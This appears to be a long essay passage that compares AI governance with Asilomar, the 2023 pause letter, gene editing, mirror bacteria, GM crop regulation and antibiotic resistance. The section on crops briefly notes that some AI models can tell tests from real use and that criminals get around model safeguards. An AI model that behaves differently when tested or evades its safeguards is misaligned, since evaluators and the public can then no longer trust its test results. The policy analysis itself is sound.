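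The principles influenced many later lists of AI ethics, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018. But the endorsement had no legal force, and the principles did not specify any experiment to stop, any test to pass or anyone to check compliance, so a company could sign them without changing what it did. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975, by contrast, agreed on instructions that laboratories could follow immediately.

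The institute asked for much more in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that developers and independent experts could write shared safety rules. If the companies would not agree, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no frontier developer paused. Elon Musk, one of the most prominent signatories, founded the AI company xAI that same year.

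The letter had no visible effect on the training of new models, but it did get attention. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the letter was partly meant to make existential risk easier to discuss publicly, and by the end of the year governments were discussing it at Bletchley Park. ChatGPT's popularity and Hinton's warnings also contributed to that change, so the letter's own effect on it is uncertain.

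In *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), the Canadian scholars Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan argue that the whole approach was a mistake, for three reasons. First, they say it promotes longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority, and so draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Second, they object that the public had no say in the principles. Well-known critics of the industry, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent from the 2017 conference. Third, they argue that the process strengthens the industry's control over its own regulation. They note that publicly funded scientists led Berg's conference, while many of those behind the AI principles had money at stake.

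Their last criticism applies much better to the principles than to the letter. Companies had good reason to sign a vague list of principles that might make regulation seem less urgent. But the letter asked them to stop their most valuable work and asked governments to step in if they refused. Hassabis and Altman, who had signed the principles, did not sign the letter. Blue and Hogan themselves say that a pause had almost no chance because it was so contrary to the companies' interest in profit. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that calling for one served the industry.

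The criticism about public participation is stronger. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues objected at the time that the letter offered society only a "chance to adapt" to AI, as if people had no right to decide what companies should build. Cambridge's example shows that a more open process is practical. But Blue and Hogan do not show that concern about future catastrophes has reduced the effort spent on present harms. Some measures, such as giving independent evaluators access to models before release, would help with both.

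AI developers did borrow the most successful part of Asilomar, though not through either document. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework that sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. The weakness of the comparison is that a laboratory can count how many weakened bacteria survive outside their dish, but nobody has an equally reliable way to tell how a capable model will behave outside a test.

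### Edited babies and mirror bacteria

Biologists have tried to restrain themselves at least twice more. By 2015 new tools had made it much easier to edit the genes of human embryos, making changes that the resulting children would pass on to their descendants. In January 2015 Berg and Baltimore helped organize a meeting in California, modeled on Asilomar but with ethicists and lawyers taking part. The group strongly discouraged anyone from trying such edits in patients. An international summit that December said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

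In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known something of his plans but had not made them public. Other researchers condemned him almost immediately. A Chinese court found that he had practiced medicine illegally and that his team had forged ethics documents. In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison. By then a third child with edited genes had been born. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos.

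People who agreed that He Jiankui had done wrong disagreed about how to respond. In March 2019 Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium of perhaps five years, during which countries would promise not to allow the birth of any gene-edited babies. Other leading scientists preferred to develop standards under which embryo editing might eventually be acceptable. In May 2025 three organizations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium. The companies had a commercial reason for caution, because another scandal could damage public confidence in treatments that do not affect a patient's descendants. But some investors saw an opportunity, and later that year the American company Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

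The restraint scientists showed in 2015 did not stop one determined scientist, He Jiankui, partly because many clinics could have done what he did and nobody was responsible for watching them. The law then punished He and deterred imitators, which disapproval had not done. His experiment put two or three children at risk, so there was still time to strengthen the rules afterward. Some of the accidents people fear from advanced AI would not leave time to do that.

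The second warning came much earlier in a technology's development. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. People, animals and plants might have little defense against them. Nobody could make mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade. They asked funders not to support attempts to make them, but saw no need to restrict related work that might lead to new medicines. Some of the scientists had been working toward mirror cells and gave up that goal. Scientists and policy experts discussed the warning at the 2025 Asilomar meeting and at a conference in Paris that June.

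This warning resembles the 1974 pause more than the embryo editing case does. It came from people in the field and named a specific thing not to make. It was also easy to follow, because no company had a mirror bacterium to sell. But it requires lasting restraint, while the biologists of 1974 had to hold out for only seven months. That restraint will become harder to maintain as the necessary methods get cheaper, and the warning would not stop a secret weapons program.

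Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it becomes a business. He thinks it is already too late to do much about AI. That goes too far, because governments ended CFC production while it supported a large and profitable industry, although the companies in that industry had substitutes to sell.

### Why the pause of 1974 held

Only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments in 1974. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who attended the 2025 meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that the number of people involved was "very tiny", which made it possible to keep the work more or less under control. He doubts that such a meeting could succeed now that the tools are cheap and widespread. Few companies can build the leading AI systems, so frontier AI resembles the biology of 1974 in this respect more than today's biology does. But these companies are divided between rival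 countries, and some publish their models for anyone to alter. The developers of Evo 2, a biological AI model, left dangerous human viruses out of its training data. Within a month of its publication, a user had added them back and shared the result.

The scientists also depended on public money. The NIH did not impose the pause, but the scientists knew that it would soon write rules and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them. No agency has that power over frontier developers, which rely on investors and customers. A government that wanted similar influence would have to pass a law or attach conditions to something the companies need, such as public contracts or permission to build data centers. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and contains no request to pause.

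There was little commercial pressure to resume the experiments. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) said there had "as yet been no practical application" of recombinant DNA. Boyer helped to found Genentech 14 months after the meeting, and the breach in San Francisco happened less than a year after that. In 2008 Berg warned that scientists from public institutions had to act early, and that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". AI companies already sell their models to very many people, and each company needs a better model soon to keep its customers.

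The request was also modest. It covered two types of experiment, and participants at a meeting a few months later would decide what precautions would make the work acceptable. The 2023 letter covered every system more powerful than GPT-4 and did not say what developers would have to show before they could resume. A narrower AI pause, like the one the conditional treaty would impose on models that fail an audit, might be more likely to succeed, but developers and governments would first have to agree on a test they trusted.

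Finally, the people who asked for the pause in 1974 were among those who would have to stop. Hassabis and Amodei support an AI pause only if their competitors join. Berg and his colleagues did not wait for such a guarantee, because a biologist who stopped alone risked losing scientific credit but not a company. Losing credit could still hurt a scientist. After Mertz dropped her experiment in 1971, Cohen, Boyer and another of Berg's students, John Morrow, copied animal genes in bacteria without telling Berg. Cohen and Boyer got the patent, which did not name Mertz.

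## Genetically modified crops: precaution, trade and public trust

Biologists at Asilomar worked out precautions for laboratories. By the mid-1990s companies had engineered seeds that they wanted farmers to plant across whole continents, and governments had to decide how much evidence of safety to require first. The United States and the European Union chose differently, and their dispute shaped a treaty, ended in a trade case and still affects what European farmers can grow. People who work on AI governance have drawn opposite lessons from it.

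### Judging the product or the process

Most genetically modified (GM) crops on the market either survive a weedkiller or make a protein that kills insects. In 1986 the US government decided that its existing laws could deal with such plants. The Department of Agriculture checks whether a new plant could become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates plants that produce their own pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food safety. All three are supposed to judge the product itself, regardless of how it was made. In 1992 the FDA said that GM foods would need no special approval if they were much like foods already on sale.

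European law has treated genetic engineering itself as a reason for extra scrutiny since 1990. Purnhagen and Wesseler point out in *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle* that the EU considers how a plant was made when deciding whether it needs authorization, but then assesses the plant itself. The EU also exempts plants that breeders create by using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. Two plants that survive the same weedkiller can therefore face very different rules if one was genetically engineered and the other came from random mutation.

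By 2015 the United States had approved more than 100 GM crops with a single engineered trait and the EU fewer than 40, according to Kenneally and O'Farrell (2025). The difference on farms was much larger. American farmers planted over 70 million hectares of GM crops in 2013. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption…* (Mohorčich, 2018) reports that Europeans could legally grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that covered about 100,000 hectares in Spain.

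Europe still imports large amounts of GM soybeans and maize, mostly for animal feed. Allmark (2025) calls this a paradox that puts Europe's own plant breeders at a disadvantage. There is some logic to restricting cultivation more than imports, because a growing crop can affect neighboring fields and wild plants in ways that animal feed can't. But the policy is hard to reconcile with the fear that made GM food so unpopular in Europe, which was mostly about eating it.

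### One crop under two versions of precaution

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong one. Under the weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong form, whoever proposes a risky activity, "rather than the public", bears the burden of proof. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes this form from the Wingspread Declaration, a late-1990s statement by a group of academics and campaigners.

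Purnhagen and Wesseler set out an economic model of when waiting makes sense, and a simplified version of it shows how far apart the two forms are. Suppose a government has to decide whether farmers may plant a new insect-resistant maize. Introducing it costs €10 million, which nobody can recover, and brings €12 million in benefits in the first year. There is a 90% chance that it brings another €15 million in the second year. There is a 10% chance that it instead does lasting damage worth *L*, for example by killing useful insects. If the government waits a year, researchers will find out which is true, and it can then approve the maize only if it is harmless. In millions of euros, the expected results are

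- approving now: −10 + 12 + (0.9 × 15) − 0.1*L* = 15.5 − 0.1*L*
- waiting a year: 0.9 × (15 − 10) = 4.5

| Possible damage, *L* | Approve now | Wait a year | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.5 | 4.5 | Approve | Refuse |
| 130 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Wait | Refuse |
| 200 | −4.5 | 4.5 | Wait | Refuse |

In the middle row, the government should wait even though it expects the maize to do more good than harm, because waiting a year removes the chance of a €130 million loss. Read in this way, the weak form compares the cost of delay with the damage that delay might prevent. Under the strong form, the company has to show that the maize is safe, which it cannot do while there is a 10% chance of damage, or even a chance of one in 1,000. The benefits that farmers lose in the meantime do not affect the decision.

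Waiting helps in this example only because researchers learn something during the year. Allmark found that Europe's strict rules led to fewer field trials, which researchers and farmers use to find out what a crop does. A government that postpones a decision and discourages trials gives up the first year's benefits and may know no more when the year ends.

Purnhagen and Wesseler report that researchers have applied a fuller version of the model to several crops, including insect-resistant maize, sugar beet and a disease-resistant banana. In each case, the irreversible damage would have to be far larger than the evidence suggests to justify delay. They conclude that approving these crops immediately would be consistent with the precautionary principle, and they criticise European courts for dropping Rio's reference to irreversible damage from their definition of it. However, the worst harm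 may be one that nobody thought to include in the model. Purnhagen and Wesseler note that unforeseen benefits are possible too. For a crop, these might roughly offset the unforeseen harms, but no later benefit could make up for a technology that killed everyone.

### The Cartagena Protocol

Governments wrote a precautionary rule into international law in January 2000, when they adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which took effect in 2003. The University of Saskatchewan's *Risk Appropriate Science Based Innovation Regulations* describes the protocol as a part of the UN treaty on biological diversity that aims to make it safe to move living modified organisms between countries. The term covers organisms that can pass on their altered genes, such as seeds and live fish, but not flour or cooking oil.

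An exporter must notify the importing country before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, and supply information about the risks. The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. It may accept, refuse, set conditions or ask for more information. The exporter cannot treat silence as consent. The country must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it can require the exporter to pay for, but it may refuse the shipment even when scientists are uncertain how much harm the organism could do. An exporter with new evidence can ask the country to reconsider.

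The big grain exporters won a large exception. The consent procedure does not cover grain for eating, animal feed or processing, even though a shipload of maize consists of living seeds and such grain makes up far more of the trade than seed for planting. A country that approves a crop for these uses at home has 15 days to tell the others through the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online exchange where governments post laws, decisions and risk assessments. Importing countries can then apply their own rules. The exchange is still in use, and its 2026 entry *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 of the European Parliament and of the Council* records the latest European law.

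More than 170 parties have joined the protocol, including the European Union, China, India and Brazil, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have not. By Mohorčich's figures, the United States, Canada and Argentina had 58% of the world's GM cropland in 2016. Companies in countries that have not joined must still obey the laws of the countries they sell to, so the protocol protects importing countries from their exports too. It does not give importing countries a say over what exporting countries grow.

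### The European freeze and the trade ruling

GM food reached European shops during a food safety crisis. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably died from eating beef infected with mad cow disease, after officials had told the public for years that beef was safe. An agricultural economist quoted in Seed World's *Communicating with Consumers* (2021) remembers "a total breakdown of trust among European consumers", who saw the affair as a conspiracy between industry and government. American GM soybeans arrived that year. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary soybeans, so shoppers could not avoid them.

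Opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France between 1996 and 1999, and from 51% to 81% in Greece. The British supermarket chain Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, and nearly every major European chain followed. The EU approved no new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999 five member states, including France and Italy, said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM ingredients. The EU resumed approvals in May 2004, after those rules were in place.

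The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the freeze at the World Trade Organization in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused "undue delay" in handling applications and that six member states had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM crops were safe or on whether Europe could require approval before sale. It also declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol, because the complaining countries were not parties to it.

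The winners gained little from the case. The EU had already resumed approvals, mostly for imports, and a 2015 law allowed member states to ban GM farming for reasons other than safety, such as land use, which more than half of them did. Europe's caution had also spread to developing countries. ITIF's *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022), from an American think tank that favors new technology, blames European diplomacy for this and calls the results there unhappy. Mohorčich also attributes the spread to poor countries' fear of losing European customers if their crops seemed contaminated. In 2002 Zambia refused American GM maize during a food shortage.

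In *The Prometheus Principle*, Applegate (2001) proposed using the precautionary principle to bring countries' GM rules closer together. Leonelli later concluded that the transatlantic conflict "cannot and should not be solved", because the two sides hold irreconcilable views of how to regulate risk. The trade case supports Leonelli, since a ruling about deadlines and paperwork could not settle how much uncertainty Europeans should accept in their food.

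### Europe's new rules for edited plants

Europe has since moved partway toward judging the product. Newer techniques can make small changes to a plant's own genes, sometimes the same ones ordinary breeding could produce. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants altered this way fell under the GM rules. The European Parliament and the member states adopted a new law on 17 June 2026.

The law creates two categories of plants, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). The first is for plants with a limited number of changes that could have come about through conventional breeding. Once officials have checked that a plant qualifies, they will treat it like any other. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GM rules, which require a risk assessment and authorization. Europe Sun's *EP adopts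 new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that Parliament insisted on keeping plants that tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides out of the first category, whatever the size of the change. Most existing GM crops have these traits, so the new law still reflects the distrust of the 1990s.

The European Commission says the new rules apply from 17 July 2028 and the old ones remain in force until then. Two lawsuits may interfere. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the Slovak government and a group led by a German organic breeding association have each sued the EU. Announcing the Slovak case, Prime Minister Robert Fico spoke of health worries and said it was all about business again (Týden's *Fico* (2026)).

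### What happened to safety and trust

The harm that people feared from eating GM crops has not appeared. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 studies and found no good evidence that approved GM crops were more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. They found no conclusive proof of environmental damage either, although weeds had become resistant to a popular weedkiller because farmers relied on it heavily. The European Commission had reached a similar conclusion about safety in 2010, after funding 130 research projects over 25 years. Because the approved crops had all passed some kind of review, their safety could show either that the technology was never very dangerous or that the reviews worked.

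The best-known failure involved StarLink maize, which contained an insect-killing protein that broke down slowly in digestion, as some allergens do. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore approved it in 1998 only as animal feed. In September 2000 a laboratory working for campaigners found StarLink in taco shells from a supermarket. Farmers had planted it on less than 1% of American maize land, but grain companies mix the harvests of many farms. Food companies recalled around 300 products, and Japan and South Korea cut their purchases of American maize. Government scientists tested blood from people who reported allergic reactions and found no sign that StarLink had caused them. The agency stopped approving crops for feed alone, because it could no longer assume that thousands of farmers and grain handlers would keep them separate.

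Public opinion did not follow the scientific reviews. The Pew Research Center found in 2014 that 88% of the scientists it surveyed thought GM foods were safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Ignorance explains only part of the gap. Mohorčich notes that the public has consistently supported medical uses of genetic engineering more than food uses. Patients who take insulin from engineered microbes get an obvious benefit, while GM crops mostly lowered farmers' costs, and shoppers saw little of the savings.

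In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has long estimated that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children every year, and that half of them die within twelve months of losing their sight. Purnhagen and Wesseler cite a calculation that not having the rice cost India more than $700 million over ten years.

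Researchers disagree about how much of that cost to blame on regulators and campaigners. Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was not ready. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to make much difference. Breeders had a version with far more by 2005, but in later field trials in the Philippines it yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. Part of the $700 million estimate therefore probably reflects delays in plant breeding rather than opposition. Later delays are easier to attribute to opponents. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, after food regulators in several rich countries had judged the rice safe, but a Philippine court stopped it in April 2024 on precautionary grounds.

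### A warning for AI

Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, applied this history to AI in *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*. He begins with a description of GM crops that doesn't name them and that a reader could easily take for AI. The technology, as he describes it, has been long in coming, is led by American companies, and promises longer lives and less poverty. Most scientists and officials consider its products safe, but some commentators warn of a planetary catastrophe, and it has been a subject of science fiction for years.

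Good science and official confidence did not secure the future of GM crops. Mohorčich's research helps explain why. GM companies saw their work as humanitarian and good for the environment, so the backlash surprised them. The public saw them as secretive and aggressive. The companies had prepared for questions about toxicity, so they had little answer to objections about corporate power or the control of food. An AI developer that answers every worry with a test result could make the same mistake, as could a government that waits for a scandal before asking people what they want from AI.

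The parallel between GM crops and AI has weaknesses. Europeans could refuse GM food without giving up anything they valued, but many people already use AI and would notice its absence. Opinion may also have reversed geographically, with Americans now warier of AI than continental Europeans, who were more opposed to GM food. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. If a backlash comes, it may start in the United States, where most frontier developers are based, and that would affect them much more than losing some foreign customers.

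Grotto's comparison also depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. A backlash against a safe crop wastes its benefits. Experts have not reached a comparable agreement that future AI systems will be safe, and if those systems are dangerous, a backlash that slows them down could be useful.

### A model for AI

Others see the European freeze as something to copy. *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, a 2023 essay, asks whether protests could bring about a US-led pause in AI development. It finds the GM case encouraging because a small number of campaigners succeeded against rich opponents, without a GM disaster to help them. Events unrelated to GM food, such as mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, changed the public mood. Campaigners also had allies in government, especially in Green parties, and any one country could act without waiting for the rest.

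The essay casts doubt on a pause in the near future, mainly because AI protesters lacked such allies. It also argues that a boycott would have less effect on AI developers because they care less about short-term profit than the seed companies did. One of its more hopeful findings, that the AI industry was lobbying less than the biotechnology industry had, is now dated because AI companies have become far richer since 2023. A more serious problem is its advice that protesters emphasize injustice, on the grounds that reasoned arguments about risk do not mobilize people. This may work, but a method that works regardless of the evidence can stop a useful technology as easily as a dangerous one, as may have happened with Golden Rice.

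A more modest defense of precaution concerns the burden of proof. Amodio, writing in a law journal in 2025, observes that environmental law treats uncertainty as a reason to act, and contrasts this with how governments approach AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes an article by seventeen researchers who want risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt far-reaching policies. That standard puts the burden of proof on regulators, while companies hold much of the evidence. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that precautionary frameworks do not suit generative AI.

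The maize example suggests a compromise. A government can ask developers for evidence without demanding proof of safety, and it can delay a decision when the possible damage is large and it will learn something by waiting. The developer would then have to run the tests, just as an exporter can be required to pay for a risk assessment under the Cartagena Protocol.

### Why a border is the wrong place to stop AI

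The right to refuse a shipment is useful when the danger arrives with the shipment, which was only partly true even for seeds. Brazilian farmers smuggled GM soybeans from Argentina and planted so many that their government legalized the crop. A published AI model is much easier to move than a sack of seed. A country can block a company's online service, as Italy briefly did with ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy. This protects its citizens from what the service does to its users, such as collecting their data.

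Refusing to approve an AI model does not protect a country's citizens from an attack that someone launches with it from abroad. Suppose the product in the earlier example were an AI model, and the 10% chance of disaster applied to every country as soon as any of them used it. A country that approved the model could still expect 15.5 − 0.1*L*. One that refused would get none of the benefits but face the same danger, so it could expect −0.1*L*. Refusing is worse by 15.5 however large *L* is, so a government that cared only about its own citizens would always approve the model.

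Refusing imports could still work if it changed what the exporter did. Monsanto abandoned its GM wheat in 2004, when the crop was close to market, partly because buyers in Europe and Japan had said they would not take it. The EU is a large enough market to put some similar pressure on AI developers. But wheat that nobody abroad will buy is useless to an American farmer who exports, whereas a powerful AI model refused abroad would keep most of its value to the company's domestic customers or its government.

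Precaution against the worst AI harms has to begin where developers train their models, above all in the United States and China. The Cartagena Protocol is weakest here, because it gives rights to importing countries but leaves exporting countries free to do as they choose at home. Its system for sharing information would be easier to apply to AI. Developers could notify a shared register before releasing a model and file their test results there, so that countries without an AI laboratory would at least know about new models before their release.

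### Crops do not try to get around the rules

Regulators test a crop by feeding it to animals, checking how its proteins digest and growing it in trial fields. The results are informative because maize behaves much the same in a trial as on a farm, and hardly anyone wants to make it poisonous. Some of the harms people fear from AI involve deliberate action. Criminals look for ways around a model's safeguards, and some models can distinguish a test from real use, so good test results and years without an accident are less reassuring than they would be for a crop.

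*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, suggests that widely accessible but very risky AI might suit governance like that used for genetic engineering. This approach fits systems that stay on a developer's own computers, where a license can be granted and revoked, better than it fits published models. StarLink reached taco shells even though nobody was trying to break the restriction on its use, because that restriction depended on thousands of people who had little reason to enforce it. A license that forbids dangerous uses of a published model depends on the good behavior of everyone who downloads the model, including those who download it to misuse it.

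The argument over whether to regulate the product or the process also applies to AI. A rule that covers every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation is based on the process, while an audit of what a model can do is based on the product. The audit is closer to what matters but harder to apply. Europe used the process to decide which plants to examine and then examined the plants themselves, and the same order makes sense for AI. But Europe will have taken ten years, from the court ruling of 2018 to the summer of 2028, to adjust its process rule to new techniques. A computation cutoff that took as long to revise would be useless well before the revision was complete.

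## Antibiotic resistance: a shared resource that use destroys

Unlike GM food, antibiotic resistance already kills more than a million people a year, and hardly anyone disputes what causes it. World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted a global plan against it in 2015, and people working on resistance have since borrowed ideas from climate and ozone policy. If scientific agreement about a danger were enough to make governments act, we would expect them to have acted on resistance.

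### How treatment wears out a drug

Antibiotics kill bacteria or stop them from multiplying. They are one kind of antimicrobial, a group of drugs that also includes treatments for viruses, fungi and parasites. WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance* defines resistance as what happens when microbes change over time and no longer respond to these drugs. Bacteria divide quickly, and errors in copying their DNA occasionally produce one that a drug cannot kill. Treatment then removes the bacteria it competes with, which makes it easier for the resistant one to multiply.

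Suppose an infection contains a million bacteria, ten of them resistant. A course of treatment kills 9,999 in every 10,000 of the susceptible bacteria and none of the resistant ones.

| | Susceptible | Resistant | Share resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 999,990 | 10 | 0.001% |
| After one course | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| If the survivors multiply back to a million | 909,000 | 91,000 | 9% |
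| After a second course | 91 | 91,000 | 99.9% |

Most patients recover after the first course, because the immune system can destroy the few bacteria that remain. But if some of these bacteria spread to another person, the drug is less likely to work for that person. This can happen whether or not the first patient needed the drug. Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2024) stress in *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems* that even prudent use can make a drug less effective. Ending unnecessary use would slow this loss, but nothing can stop it completely while doctors treat infections with antibiotics.

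Bacteria can also pass resistance to one another on plasmids, small rings of DNA that sometimes move between species. Using an antibiotic on a farm can therefore make infections harder to treat in a hospital, since farmers and doctors use many of the same classes of antibiotic. Making more pills does not restore the drug's effect. Nobody can say exactly how much of that effect each use takes away.

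### Estimating the deaths

Death certificates seldom mention resistance, so researchers have to estimate how many people it kills. The best-known figures come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, which published its first worldwide estimate in The Lancet in 2022. Its researchers started with all deaths that involved an infection and divided them by type of infection and by the bacterium responsible. They then estimated how often each bacterium resisted each drug and how much resistance raised the risk of death. They used statistical models to fill the gaps for countries with few data.

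The results depend on what would have happened without resistance. Suppose 1,000 patients have resistant bloodstream infections and 300 of them die. If the same patients had caught susceptible bacteria, 200 would have died. All 300 deaths are *associated* with resistance, but only the extra 100 are *attributable* to it. For 2019, the project estimated 4.95 million associated deaths and 1.27 million attributable ones.

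A second study by the project, in 2024, put the figures for 2021 at 4.71 million and 1.14 million. It also forecast more than 39 million attributable deaths between 2025 and 2050, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), or about 1.5 million a year. The forecast assumes that recent trends continue, so better hospitals or new drugs would make the number lower. The study also found that attributable deaths among children under five had fallen by more than half since 1990, while those among people over 70 had risen by more than 80%. Deaths among young children fell mostly because fewer of them died of infections of any kind, so deaths from resistance can fall even while resistance spreads.

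### Conserving drugs, supplying them and developing new ones

People often describe resistance as a tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking more. Weldon and colleagues agree but think this describes only part of the problem. They use political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources to identify nine separate collective action problems. Several concern surveillance, diagnostic tests and infection prevention, and three concern the effectiveness of the drugs.

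| Task | Why it goes undone | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve existing drugs | Each user gets the benefit and shares the loss with everyone | Prescribing rules, tests, bans on some farm uses |
| Supply drugs to people who lack them | Every country needs a minimum supply, and some cannot afford it | Access funds, cheap licenses |
| Develop new drugs | Whoever pays for a new drug bears the cost, and everyone benefits | Research grants, payments that do not depend on sales |

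The usual way to conserve antibiotics is stewardship, which means giving patients the right drug, and only when they need it. To help doctors choose, WHO sorts antibiotics into three groups: Access drugs for common infections, Watch drugs, which are more likely to drive resistance, and Reserve drugs, which are a last resort. But a doctor with a very sick patient and no quick test has a strong reason to prescribe, and progress has been slow. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) cites an August study that found persistent overuse in 72% of the countries and territories with data. Britain spent over £560 million on its program against resistance between 2020 and 2024. *Antimicrobial resistance* (Public Accounts Committee, 2025), a parliamentary report, found that farmers were using fewer antibiotics but that the country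 had made very little progress against resistant infections in people.

Farm bans have had clearer results. For decades, farmers fed healthy animals low doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. Denmark banned one such drug, avoparcin, in 1995 because it is closely related to vancomycin, an important hospital antibiotic. In Danish chickens, the share of one gut bacterium resistant to this group of drugs fell from 73% in 1995 to 6% in 2000. In pigs, the share hardly changed until farmers also cut back on another antibiotic, tylosin. The pigs' bacteria carried the genes for resistance to both drugs close together, so tylosin use had preserved resistance to avoparcin. A ban can restore some of a drug's effectiveness, but regulators may have to restrict several drugs at once.

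WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) reports that 71% of countries said they used no growth promoters in 2022 and that antimicrobial use in animals fell by 5% between 2020 and 2022. It warns that farm use could still reach about 142,000 tonnes by 2040, almost 30% more than in 2019. Weldon and colleagues cite an earlier projection that implies about 188,000 tons for farms by 2030. The gap between these forecasts suggests that nobody measures farm use very well. Agricultural businesses and veterinarians have resisted more open reporting, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate*.

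Conserving antibiotics can conflict with getting them to patients who need them. Weldon and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.7 million people a year die of infections that existing drugs could potentially treat, more than four times the number of deaths that researchers attribute to resistance. A campaign that only reduced prescriptions could therefore cause deaths in countries where many patients get no antibiotics at all. Poor access also increases resistance. Untreated infections spread, and patients who can afford only a few pills, or who buy weak counterfeits, may kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones.

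Access to antibiotics is a weakest-link problem, like containing a dangerous organism, because resistant bacteria from a country with poor health care can reach every other country. Rich countries would protect themselves by paying for treatment abroad, but they have not paid for enough of it. A trust fund set up in 2019 supports national efforts against resistance. The Global Antibiotic Research and Development Partnership (GARDP), a nonprofit, negotiates licenses that allow cheaper production of new antibiotics. In 2025 its researchers estimated that eight large developing countries had about 1.5 million infections with some of the most resistant bacteria in 2019, and that only 7% of the patients got an appropriate drug.

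The market discourages the third task, developing new drugs. A company normally earns more by selling more, but doctors should use a new antibiotic as little as possible. The American company Achaogen went bankrupt in April 2019, less than ten months after regulators approved its antibiotic plazomicin. Regulators approved only 12 new antibiotics between 2017 and 2021, and ten of them belonged to classes that bacteria had already begun to resist.

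Weldon and colleagues describe the question of who should pay for a new drug as a volunteer's dilemma. In their example, every country gains 5 if any country pays, and paying costs 1. A country that pays is left with 4. One that waits gets 5 if another country pays and nothing if none does, so waiting is just as good as paying when there is an 80% chance that another country will pay. If two countries choose independently and each pays 80% of the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy, and there is a 4% chance that nobody pays. With ten countries, the same balance requires each to pay only about 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody pays rises to 17%, even though the drug would help five times as many countries.

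England has tried to remove the link between a drug company's income and its sales. In 2022 its health service began paying a fixed annual fee, of up to £10 million each, for two antibiotics. The fee stays the same however many patients need the drug, so a company can make a profit without encouraging doctors to prescribe more. The Public Accounts Committee calls this model world-leading. It is too soon to know whether it will produce new drugs, since development often takes a decade or more. Britain accounts for a small part of world spending on medicines, so companies will need similar payments from other countries, each of which may prefer to wait.

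### Many plans and little money

The 2015 global action plan asked every country to write a plan of its own, and most have. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries now have one, up from 79 in 2017. But of the 183 countries that answered the survey, only 22%, or about 40, say their plan has the necessary funding and is fully implemented.

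Other counts give different figures because they measure different things. In 2024, 10% of countries reported dedicated domestic funding for their plans. Health Policy Watch reports that 29% had plans with costs and a budget, but a budget doesn't guarantee that the money is available, and some countries rely on foreign donors. Governments also assess themselves in the survey, so the true position may be worse. By any of these measures, most countries have not funded everything they promised.

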